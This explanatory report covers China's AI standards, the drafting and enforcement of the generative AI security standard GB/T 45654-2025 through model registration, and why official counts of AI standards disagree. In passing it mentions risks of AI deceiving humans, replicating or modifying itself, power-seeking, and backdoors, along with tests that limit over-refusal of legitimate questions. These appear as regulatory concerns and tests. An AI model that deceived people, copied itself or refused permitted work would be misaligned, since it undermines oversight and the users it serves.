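# China's National AI Standards and Public Funding for AI Safety Research

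## China's standards system and its science funders

China's government publishes national technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and funds part of the country's AI safety research through state science programmes. People assessing how seriously China takes the risks of AI often point to one or the other because both leave public records, such as a standard's number and date of issue or the size of a research grant. One often repeated comparison comes from a 2025 Time magazine op-ed by Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. Tse wrote in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of that year than in the previous three years combined.

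Tse's sentence refers to AI standards of every kind, although it appears in a paragraph about safety. A national AI standard could cover the benchmarking of computing power or the behavior of a chatbot. Interpreting the figure requires knowing which documents it includes, who issued them, whether they are mandatory, and what the Chinese word translated as "safety" meant in each. The number also needs checking because Chinese bodies count their standards in different ways.

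### The tiers of Chinese standards

China's Standardization Law sets the basic rules for standards. According to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*, the standing committee of the national legislature adopted the law in 1988 and revised it in 2017, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2018. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, provides an English version, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). The law distinguishes national, sector, local, association and enterprise standards. National standards are either mandatory or recommended.

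| Tier | Who issues it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises, approves it | Everyone |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authority | Nobody, though the state encourages its use |
| National guidance document (GB/Z) | The national standards authority | Nobody; it gives advice |
| Sector standard | A ministry, for its own industry | Nobody, though the state encourages its use |
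| Local standard | Provincial governments and some cities | Nobody, though the state encourages its use |
| Association standard | Industry associations, learned societies, alliances of firms | Members who agree to it, and others by choice |
| Enterprise standard | A company, or several together | The companies that adopt it |

The law reserves mandatory standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, environmental safety and the basic needs of economic and social management. No one may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that falls short of one, and violators face civil liability, administrative penalties and, in the worst cases, prosecution. Recommended national standards supplement the mandatory ones and serve needs common to many industries. A ministry may write a sector standard only where no recommended national standard exists, and no lower-tier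 standard may be less strict than a mandatory one. Guidance documents carry the prefix of the national series, but the law's list of standards does not include them, so anyone counting "national standards" has to decide whether to include them.

Recommended standards also have some legal force. Companies must disclose which standards they follow, and a company is liable under civil law if its product fails a standard it has declared.

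Association standards are the newest tier. Before the 2017 revision, the government held most of the power to set standards; the reform added market-driven ones. SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* nonetheless judged that the government still had the leading role and that market-driven standards needed fostering. An association standard on AI safety is mainly evidence about the industry, and only indirect evidence of the state's intentions.

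### Standards beside laws, regulations and frameworks

China's national legislature, which makes its laws, has not passed a general law on AI, although legal scholars have circulated several drafts. Regulations rank below laws but still bind companies. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng listed three sets of regulations, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led most of them. The generative AI rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, in effect require a licence, because the developer of a public chatbot or image generator must assess it and file it with the regulator before launch. This report calls that process model registration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

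The Interim Measures leave much of the detail to lower-level documents. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the draft technical requirements for such services as supporting documents that turn the Measures into specific, practical demands. Those requirements later became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) shows that the drafters meant the standard to support filing, registration and testing. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but this understates its force in practice. A company cannot legally launch a public model without filing it, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats passing the standard as part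 of that filing.

Policy frameworks are even less binding. The AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in September 2024, sets out risks and possible countermeasures but imposes no obligations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox. A second version followed in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. The framework matters mainly for the measures that follow from it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, liken it to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards institute, NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. A mention of a risk in a framework is therefore weaker evidence than a standard that sets a test for it, though it may come earlier.

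### The bodies that issue and draft them

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approve, number and publish national standards, and both names appear on the cover of each one. Technical committees of officials, researchers and companies draft the standards, and two of these committees matter most for AI.

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, drafts most of the national standards on AI safety and security. It is formally a committee of SAC, but Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC, which they call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. This explains why accounts of GB/T 45654 differ. China Media Project credits the CAC with releasing the standard, while its cover names SAMR and SAC, and its preface lists TC260 as the committee in charge. In March 2026 TC260 set up a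 working group, WG9, solely for AI safety. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had covered AI safety along with quantum computing and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

SC42, whose full designation is SAC/TC28/SC42, drafts general and technical AI standards. It has the same number as the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that it is that subcommittee's national counterpart. TC260 also mirrors an ISO/IEC subcommittee. The Chinese SC42 had 17 working groups by July 2025, according to SESEC. A coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, plans the overall system and decides which committee should take which subject.

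The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) works on sector-level standards. In December 2024 it founded an AI standards committee, MIIT/TC01, which was the ministry's first technical committee, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). The committee began with 41 members from research institutes, universities and companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba. Its remit covers datasets, hardware, large models and AI risk, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). A year later it had more than 800 member organisations. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* identifies potential competition with SC42, which already had a system of national standards and influence abroad.

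A few institutes staff all of this work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) hosts the secretariats of both TC260 and SC42, and is listed first among the some forty organisations that drafted GB/T 45654. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, is listed second, and it released the Governance Framework with TC260. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, is secretary-general of the ministry's committee, MIIT/TC01, and a vice-chair of TC260's WG9. Because of this overlap, the three committees' work on AI safety is not three independent signs of concern about it.

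### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), translated as "safety" in "AI safety", also means "security". In English, safety is protection from accidental harm and security is protection from deliberate harm, according to CSET's translation of *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. The translator chose between the two words case by case.

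As a result, GB/T 45654 has two English titles. Its Chinese drafters used "Basic security requirements", while CSET preferred "safety", reasoning that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is debatable, because the first risk in the standard's appendix is incitement to subvert state power, which few English speakers would consider an accident.

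The ambiguity of *anquan* also affects how to read statements by China's leaders. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warned that the word can refer to the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad, but also to the cybersecurity of models and the policing of political content. For years, he argued, when senior officials called for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a Communist Party leadership meeting that sets long-term policy, called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "safety". Sheehan concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because the clause followed food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public security that also covers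 disaster relief, while generative AI's content had a separate section. Later official commentary was more mixed. An explainer mentioned employment and privacy, while a *People's Daily* op-ed called for research into "frontier safety technology".

China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, reads *anquan* very differently from Sheehan. It argues that official "AI safety" puts the regime's political security first, and that Western researchers who see a convergence of concerns are mistaken. But its main evidence is GB/T 45654, while Sheehan's is a party decision. Both readings can be right about their own document, which is a good reason to interpret *anquan* separately in each one.

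A count of China's AI safety standards depends on whether *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security". In April 2025 China finalised three national standards on generative AI, covering services, data annotation and training data. Their Chinese titles, which appear in CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), all open with the phrase for "cybersecurity technology", which contains *anquan*. A title search for the word would therefore find all three, whatever their content. Translating it as "safety" would add three AI safety standards to the count for that month, although the same documents look like an extension of China's cybersecurity regime if the word is translated as "security".

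### Frontier AI safety

The narrower term "frontier AI safety" avoids some of this trouble. It refers to work on severe risks from the most capable general models, such as humans losing control of a system or a model helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives examples from Chinese laboratories, including tests for "power-seeking" in language models and methods of "unlearning", which remove knowledge from a model after training.

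Most of what GB/T 45654 regulates lies outside that definition. Its appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", ranging from separatism to pornography, and the rules on them are a form of content control. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing other people's trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information, which are problems of product reliability. The standard also covers data security. For instance, it requires providers to train and run models in separate environments to prevent data leaks. Many of the 31 risks are serious harms, but no entry mentions loss of control or assistance with weapons.

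Ng pointed out that the tools built for content control could serve other ends. For example, a regulator who already requires a safety assessment before launch could add questions about biological weapons to it. The tools are therefore some evidence of regulatory capacity, even where they are now used for something else. Chinese institutions also distinguish content safety from frontier safety. When CAICT revised its AI safety benchmark in February 2026, it kept "content safety" as one category and added "frontier safety" as another, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

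### The state's science funders

Research money comes through other channels. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the state's main funder of basic research, and scientists apply to its published funding calls. The science ministry has national programmes for research on government priorities. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the ministry as the key agency for AI policy in the years after the 2017 national AI plan.

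Local governments also fund laboratories. Zhejiang province founded Zhejiang Lab, which works on intelligent computing, in 2017, and the governments of Shanghai and Beijing each established an AI safety and governance laboratory in 2024. The best-known state-backed laboratories doing their own research are Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, describes both as government-backed. Sheehan ranked Shanghai AI Lab among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research, and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new working group.

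The ambiguity of *anquan* also makes funding figures hard to interpret. A grant for "AI *anquan*" might pay for work on deceptive models, leaks of personal data or filters for political speech, and a budget total doesn't show how much went to each.

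## How a national AI standard is written, issued and enforced

GB/T 45654-2025, the security standard for generative AI services, started as a technical document that TC260 released in February 2024. It took effect as a national standard twenty months later, after going through the same procedure as any other recommended standard. That procedure shows who wrote the requirements and when outsiders could read them. The CAC enforces the standard through model registration, which it runs under its own rules.

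### From plan to publication

SAMR's 2022 rules for managing national standards (*国家标准管理办法*) list the stages in order: proposal, project approval, drafting, public comment, technical review, notification abroad, numbering, and approval and publication. The rules took effect in March 2023 and replaced a version from 1990. Che, Du and Pang write in *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (2024) that the revision discarded many management measures left over from the planned economy.

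SAC publishes plans listing the proposals it accepts. Its October 2025 plan notice covered 499 recommended standards, 287 of them new and 212 revisions. For each project, it listed the committee in charge, the drafting organisations and the number of months allowed.

It also gave each project a plan number. In 20255438-T-469, for example, the first four digits are the year and the next four are a serial number. The T means the project will produce a recommended standard, and 469 is the code of the supervising department, here SAC itself. The October 2025 notice starts at serial number 5470, so project 5438 probably entered the plan slightly earlier. A standard gets its GB/T number only at the end of the process, so a plan number is evidence that work has begun, not that a standard exists.

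Plans from the past three years mostly allow 12 to 18 months. The new projects listed first in SAC's sixth batch of plans of 2026 have 15 months. Association standards that SAC wants to turn into national ones can move much faster because their text is already written. In January 2026 SAC approved 76 such conversions and told the committees to speed up consultation and review. The first on the list, a wireless communication standard whose drafters include Huawei and ZTE, has six months.

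TC260 can also release technical documents in its own name, without waiting for SAMR and SAC, and it did so ahead of GB/T 45654. It circulated a draft in October 2023 and released the finished document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024. Companies therefore had detailed requirements to work from fourteen months before the national standard came out.

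The committee then put much the same material through the national procedure. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) appeared on TC260's website on 17 May 2024. SAMR and SAC issued the final standard on 25 April 2025, but TC260 did not upload the text to its website until 30 June, two months later. The standard took effect on 1 November.

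Its two companion standards were harder to find. SAMR and SAC issued them in the same month, but by 19 December 2025 CSET had not found a public copy of either final text. It called the delays a step backward in transparency. Some copies must have circulated, because Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China had already summarised both standards. But a foreign analyst who relies on freely available texts may be working from a draft that is a year out of date and differs from the final text in important ways.

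### The drafters

GB/T 45654 names 41 drafting organisations. CESI and CNCERT head the list, followed by universities such as Zhejiang, Fudan, Peking and Tsinghua, and several state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Many of the others are companies that the standard regulates: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant, iFlytek, MiniMax, 01.AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not help draft the 2024 technical document. Zhipu AI, Baichuan and SenseTime did, but they are not listed as drafters of the final standard.

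Both texts list Yao Xiangzhen first among their individual drafters. They also list Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the unofficial drafts of a national AI law.

Company engineers know what a model can be made to do, so their involvement in drafting probably makes the requirements more workable, but it also gives companies a chance to weaken them. Since 2025 SAC has required a fair-competition review of every draft that goes out for comment, including its effects on market entry and production costs. But according to SAC's 2025 notice, when a technical committee organises the drafting of a recommended standard, it also conducts the review, so the review provides little outside scrutiny.

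### What the standard requires

The 31 risks in the standard's appendix determine what counts as a bad piece of data or a bad answer. The tests then set numerical limits on how much of it a provider may tolerate. CSET's translation of the final text gives the main ones:

| Object of the test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
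| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

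"Illegal and unhealthy" is a term from Chinese internet regulation. Here it covers 29 of the 31 risks, all except inaccurate and unhelpful answers. A provider that finds too much of this material in a website or dataset must not train on that source. It must filter any data it does use, with keywords, classification models or human checks.

The provider also builds the test materials. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and each of the nine kinds of discrimination, but only 20 on each of the remaining risks. The library must contain at least 200 keywords for each "socialist core values" risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for trade secrets or privacy.

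The refusal tests use two further banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions a model should refuse, such as requests for separatist propaganda. The second contains questions it should normally answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Without the second bank, a developer could pass the first by having the model refuse anything political.

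These figures are less strict than they look. Each company writes its own questions, so a 90% score on an easy bank means less than the same score on a hard one, and two companies' results are not comparable. The pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 on incitement to separatism. A model could answer all 50 badly and still clear the 90% threshold if it did well elsewhere, though an official reviewing the application might well object.

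Other provisions resemble ordinary consumer protection. Users must be able to stop a provider from training on their conversations, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. Guardians must be able to limit children's use. Providers must employ people to monitor the service, and must warn users that repeated illegal prompts can lead to suspension.

The companion standards cover two parts of the process in more detail. GB/T 45652 covers pre-training and fine-tuning data, and its final version added checks for hallucinations in synthetic data, which is data generated by another model. GB/T 45674 covers annotation, in which people or software label examples for training. It separates "functional" annotation, which makes a model more capable, from "security" annotation, which makes its answers less risky.

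According to AI Safety in China, the draft annotation standard required 30% of all annotations to be security annotations, while the final version requires 3%. The final version also added a minimum of 200 examples for each of the 31 risks, or about 6,200 in total. The cut to 3% removes most of the burden for a large developer, but a small one may find the new minimum harder to meet than the percentage. Industry lobbying could explain the cut, as could a realisation that 30% was impractical, but no public record shows which.

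### What changed, and the "long-term risks" passage

The main standard changed too. Several of the most striking provisions of the 2024 technical document never reached the final text:

| Provision | Technical document, February 2024 | Public draft, May 2024 | Final standard, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to "long-term risks" | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party foundation models must already be on file | Yes | No | No |
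| Security check on the supply of chips and software | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% pass mark for answers | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
| Suspension of users who enter illegal prompts | After three in a row or five in a day | After "many" | After "many" |
| Regular inspection of models for backdoors | No | No | Yes |
| Separate rules for models that run on a device | No | No | Yes |

The first row has attracted the most attention abroad. In its general provisions, the technical document told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. It named AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, all recognisable frontier AI safety concerns. The public draft, issued less than three months later, omitted the passage, and AI Safety in China points out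 that the final standard did not restore it.

The passage was in chapter 4 of the technical document, and the assessment that companies had to perform covered only chapters 5 to 8, so neither event changed what companies had to test. The passage expressed concern about deception and self-replication, but it included no test for them, set no threshold and required companies to submit nothing. The drafters did not publish a reason for removing it. They may have thought the risks too speculative, or too hard to turn into a requirement that an assessor could check. Loss of interest is the least likely explanation, because TC260 has since included some of the same risks in its governance frameworks.

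The removal of the clause on foundation models also mattered less than it seems. The clause barred a company from building its service on someone else's model unless that model was already on file. The CAC's registration procedure has a similar effect, because only applications that use filed models can take its simplified route.

The final version strengthened the standard in one way, by restoring the 90% pass mark to the main text as something providers "shall" ensure. The May 2024 draft had moved it into an appendix "for reference". Most of the other numbers stayed in the appendix, although it grew from four pages into a detailed manual of what an assessor should inspect, what result to expect and when to record a failure.

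### How registration makes a voluntary standard bind

GB/T 45654 and its two companions are recommended standards, which are not enforceable by themselves. Registration makes them enforceable in practice, so AI Safety in China calls them "de facto requirements".

The duty to register applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which in practice broadly covers anything that could spread views to many people. This wording predates the chatbot boom, and the generative AI rules extended an existing regulatory approach to a new product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's survey of China's AI rules, shows the same wording in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on deepfakes, both of which require companies to file their algorithms.

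The company does the testing itself or pays an outside assessor to do it. Under the 2024 technical document, the company recorded whether it met each provision and attached evidence. If it did its own assessment, three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment, and the person responsible for checking its legality. Companies also hand over their keyword libraries and test questions. Officials can then see how demanding the questions were, which partly addresses the worry about easy question banks.

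The service then applies through the local office of the CAC and completes its filing with the national office. According to the CAC's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), applications that call a model already on file, for instance through a programming interface, need only register with the local office. Both kinds of product must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

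Generative AI filings have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025, which raised the total from 302 to 748. The CAC's latest notice gives a total of 1,245.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
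| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There were 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records only 48 in January and February, compared with 133 in September and October. These figures count services, and one company may file several, so they do not show how many different models China has. They also cover only successful applications, and without the number of refusals and withdrawals, nobody outside the system can calculate how often applications fail.

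For public chatbots, the standard works much like a licence, because registration is compulsory and officials can withhold it. Even Apple goes through the process. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November headline that the company had completed filing for Apple Intelligence on iPads and laptops, in addition to the devices already covered.

GB/T 45654 sets the assessment criteria, but the Interim Measures give the CAC the power to approve or refuse registration. The CAC can ask for more than the standard contains or accept less. The 2024 technical document explicitly allowed a company to report that it failed to meet a provision, explain why, and either show that another measure achieved the same effect or set out a plan to comply later. Under the final standard, assessors mark most items as compliant or non-compliant, but nothing in it says that a single failure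 rules out registration.

The filing process does not seem to be a severe bottleneck, at least in Beijing. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, and that 216 models in the city had completed the process. That was roughly a quarter of the national total at the time. Two months is still a long wait in an industry where companies release new models several times a year, and the average excludes applicants who gave up.

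### The labelling standard

GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is an example of a standard that the state has made directly binding, so its prefix is GB rather than GB/T. It requires both labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels in a file's metadata. It took effect on 1 September 2025, the same day as a labelling regulation that the CAC issued with other departments.

Labelling also began with a voluntary document, a TC260 practice guide on how to label generated content, which GB/T 45654 lists among its references. Labelling later got a mandatory standard, while the standard that covers whether an answer "harms the national image" stayed in the recommended tier. Labelling is a narrow technical matter on which every product has to agree, since a hidden label is useless if other companies' software cannot read it. It is also easy to inspect, because the label is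 either there or not. A judgement about harm to the national image is much less precise, and a recommended standard lets TC260 leave the details to appendices and the CAC apply them case by case.

After launch, a missing label is itself a violation of GB 45438, a mandatory standard. A chatbot whose score on its own question bank falls from 92% to 88% has breached only a recommended standard, so a regulator would have to rely on the Interim Measures or another law to punish the company. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest of AI law, lists a crackdown by internet regulators on false information spread without AI labels.

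### Enforcement and its gaps

There is evidence of large-scale enforcement, but much of it is hard to interpret. In July 2026 the CAC reported that, in the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's digest for that month. The product count is more than ten times the number of services on file, so the campaign must have reached far beyond the well-known chatbots. The totals do not separate unregistered services from those that broke some other rule, or indicate how many had failed a test in GB/T 45654. They show that the CAC will remove AI products from the market, but they are poor evidence that companies keep to the standard once registered.

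In a note to its translation, CSET doubts that companies will comply in full. It calls the enforceability of the stricter measures unclear because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Under the standard, companies are to reassess a model after every important update, but they organise this in-house and the standard does not define "important". A regulator that examines a service before launch may therefore know little about the version running a year later.

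The rules are even harder to enforce for models that run on a phone or laptop. The final standard requires these models to screen their own output with keyword lists, keep safety logs and fetch updates when they connect to the internet. The CAC checks such products before launch. Yicai reported that seven on-phone services completed filing in July and August 2026, and three more followed in the next two months. After launch, compliance depends largely on the user. According to AI Safety in China, the rules may also apply to some open-source models that organisations install on their own machines, but there is no clear way to enforce them there.

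Regulating services only partly covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public". Alibaba and DeepSeek publish open weights and also run public chatbots, which they have to register. It is less clear whether a developer that only uploads weights provides a service. Anyone who builds a public product on those weights in China must register it, but a person who downloads them for private use need not, and can remove the safeguards by further training. The pass marks apply to the model as its provider serves it, so they guarantee little about altered copies.

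Some Chinese legal scholars would loosen the rules further. In May 2025 Zhang Linghan, one of the drafters of GB/T 45654, and He Jiaxin proposed exempting open-source developers from some obligations, such as registering their algorithms, if they meet strict conditions. These included non-profit use, published risk assessments and safeguards against misuse. They acknowledged that models without safeguards could become "breeding grounds" for misuse, but argued that public disclosure would serve much of the purpose of registration. AI Safety in China describes some of the conditions as impractical, because developers can do little to monitor or patch a model once it is on other people's computers.

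A company can train a powerful model and use it for its own research or software development without filing anything, because it offers no public service. This is reasonable for most of the 31 risks, since a model cannot spread pornography or defame anyone if only its developers can talk to it. The omission is more serious for the dangers in the deleted "long-term risks" passage, because a model that could copy itself or help design a weapon might do harm inside the company that built it, before the company applied to the CAC.

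## Counts of AI standards and why they disagree

By July 2025 China had published 83 national and 53 sector standards on AI, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). In September SAMR announced a much smaller total, which the law firm HSF Kramer gives as 30 national standards issued and another 84 in development. SC42 and SAMR must have counted differently, since China did not withdraw most of its AI standards over the summer.

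Other totals count different things. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) counts 280 standards "identified" for the national AI system in July 2025 and 344 in December. According to another SESEC report, MIIT/TC01, the industry ministry's AI committee, had taken 88 standards through working-group review by 30 December. The newest domestic total dates from 26 August 2026, when an MIIT official told a press conference that China had formulated nearly 200 "key standards", according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November SAMR gave a separate total for international standards, reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The main official target comes from guidelines that MIIT and three other bodies issued in 2024, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for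 the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025).

| Date | Figure | Unit | Rule of inclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | More than 50 by 2026 | New national and sector standards (target) | Anything in a seven-part AI standards system | CSET |
| July 2025 | 83 national, 53 sector | Standards published | Part of the "AI standard system", with no list | SESEC |
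| July 2025 | 83 national, 197 sector | Standards "identified" | Part of the national framework, with no list | SESEC |
| September 2025 | 30 issued, 84 in development | National standards | Covers hardware, software, applications and security | HSF Kramer |
| December 2025 | 136 national, 208 sector | Standards "identified" or "planned" | Part of the national framework, with no list | SESEC |
| December 2025 | 88 | Standards past working-group review | Work of MIIT/TC01 only | SESEC |
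| August 2026 | Nearly 200 | "Key standards" formulated | None given | Xinhua |
| November 2026 | 78 | International standards whose development China led | 29 foundational, 49 for particular sectors | Xinhua |

Only the 83, the 53 and the 30 are supposed to be counts of issued Chinese standards. In the other rows, a "standard" may be a draft or a project that has just entered a plan. Official lists also mix these stages. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report*, a set of slides from July 2025, describes work on safety and governance as "developing 21 national standards". SAMR and SAC had issued three of the 21. Four more had plan numbers, three were guidance documents in preparation, and eleven were only proposals.

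MIIT's "nearly 200" is the hardest figure to interpret, because Xinhua gives no breakdown by tier and does not explain "key". It could refer to the 136 national and sector standards published by July 2025 plus about 60 from the following year. It could also refer to the 208 sector standards identified by December, since MIIT is responsible for sector standards in its own industries. In that case, many of the 200 might still be drafts.

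### The two SESEC reports

SESEC's two reports both give 83 as the number of national standards in July 2025, but they disagree about what those standards were.

| | National | Sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July report: published by July 2025 | 83 | 53 | 136 |
| December report: identified by July 2025 | 83 | 197 | 280 |
| December report: added since July | 53 | 11 | 64 |
| December report: identified by December 2025 | 136 | 208 | 344 |

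The sector figures can be reconciled if 53 of the 197 standards were out by July and the other 144 were still in preparation. The national figures are harder to reconcile. If China had identified 83 national standards and published all 83, it had none in preparation, yet the July report describes national projects under way in most of the working groups it covers. Leaving out guidance documents does not explain the discrepancy, because four of the projects, on operator interfaces, compilers and computing centres, were for recommended standards and had plan numbers from 2023.

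One of the labels is therefore probably wrong. The July report mislabels at least one standard, on assessing risk management, which it lists under "published standards" with only a plan number. According to SESEC's December report, that standard came out in October, as GB/T 46347-2025. If the total of 83 was compiled as loosely, it may include other standards that were not yet published.

The repetition of 53 and 136 is also suspicious. In July, 136 was the total for published national and sector standards combined. In December, it was the number of national standards alone, including 53 new projects. Whoever prepared the December figures may have mistaken the combined total for the national one and subtracted to get the 53 new projects. The 208 "sector" standards would then be everything in the system that was still unpublished.

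It could also be a coincidence. Eleven of the national projects that SESEC named in December have higher plan numbers than any in CESI's July slides, so SAC probably approved them in between. Since a single report named eleven, 53 new projects in six months is plausible.

Anyone with a clear definition of an AI standard could make a new count from SAC's public register, which gives the status and dates of each national standard. The register cannot show which definition SC42 used, because neither SESEC report lists the documents behind the totals. SESEC describes the 344 as "planned", so 136 should not be cited as the number of national AI standards in force.

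SAMR's total of 30 looks low compared with the working groups' own accounts. Five SC42 groups had issued 19 national standards by July, according to SESEC, although one on evaluating deep-learning algorithms may be counted twice. TC260's three generative AI standards and the labelling standard bring the number to about 23. That would leave only about seven for all other groups and committees combined, including SC42's groups on computer vision and autonomous driving. SAMR may have counted a shorter period or a narrower class of standards.

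*TC260 National AI Standards*, a web page by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, lists 83 national standards as published and 30 as in development, nearly the reverse of SAMR's figures. Someone may have swapped the labels, but the figures alone do not show whether this happened or who did it.

### The 2024 target

The June 2024 guidelines call on China to develop more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and to take part in at least 20 international ones. MIIT issued them with the CAC, SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency.

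Reports of the target differ. Porylo's *China Aims For AI Standards By 2026*, published the day the guidelines went online, gives it as more than 50 new national standards and leaves out the sector tier. SESEC's December report gives it as at least 50 standards "developed and published", which omits "new" and adds a requirement to publish. According to China Daily, Xiao Han, a director at SAMR, said a year after the guidelines that China had published "several" AI-related standards and planned over 50 more by the end of 2026. If Xiao was referring to the 2024 target, the number of standards still to come had not fallen in that year.

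These differences affect whether China has met the target. The original wording covers only new standards, and none of the official totals separates those formulated before June 2024 from those formulated after. If all existing standards counted, the July 2025 total of 136 would already have been more than twice what was needed. Even counting only new ones, China has very probably met the target. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 36 new national standards in 2025 alone, so 15 new sector standards would have been enough to pass 50, and 88 had passed working-group review at MIIT's committee by the end of that year.

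China could meet the target of 50 standards without issuing a single safety standard. The seven parts of the system are basic standards, supporting hardware and data, key technologies, products and services, manufacturing, other industry applications, and safety and governance. The first part has room for standards on carbon emissions and the disposal of scrap parts, and the second for standards on sensors and chips. China could also meet the target with sector standards alone.

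### The claim about the first half of 2025

Tse's comparison of the first half of 2025 with the previous three years comes from Concordia AI's own 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China, which the op-ed links to, so the count is from an outside organisation rather than SAMR. Tse's sentence doesn't include either total or a rule for deciding which documents are AI standards.

The claim is plausible. SESEC's July report gives the full numbers of nine national standards already issued, and each number ends in its year of issue. Seven are from 2025 and two are from 2022. Two of the seven are parts of the same standard, GB/T 45401, on scheduling computing devices. Counting them as one reduces the 2025 figure to six, still well above the total of two for the previous three years. But working groups reporting to a plenary meeting are likely to mention their latest work, so these nine are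 a biased sample and cannot confirm the claim for the whole system.

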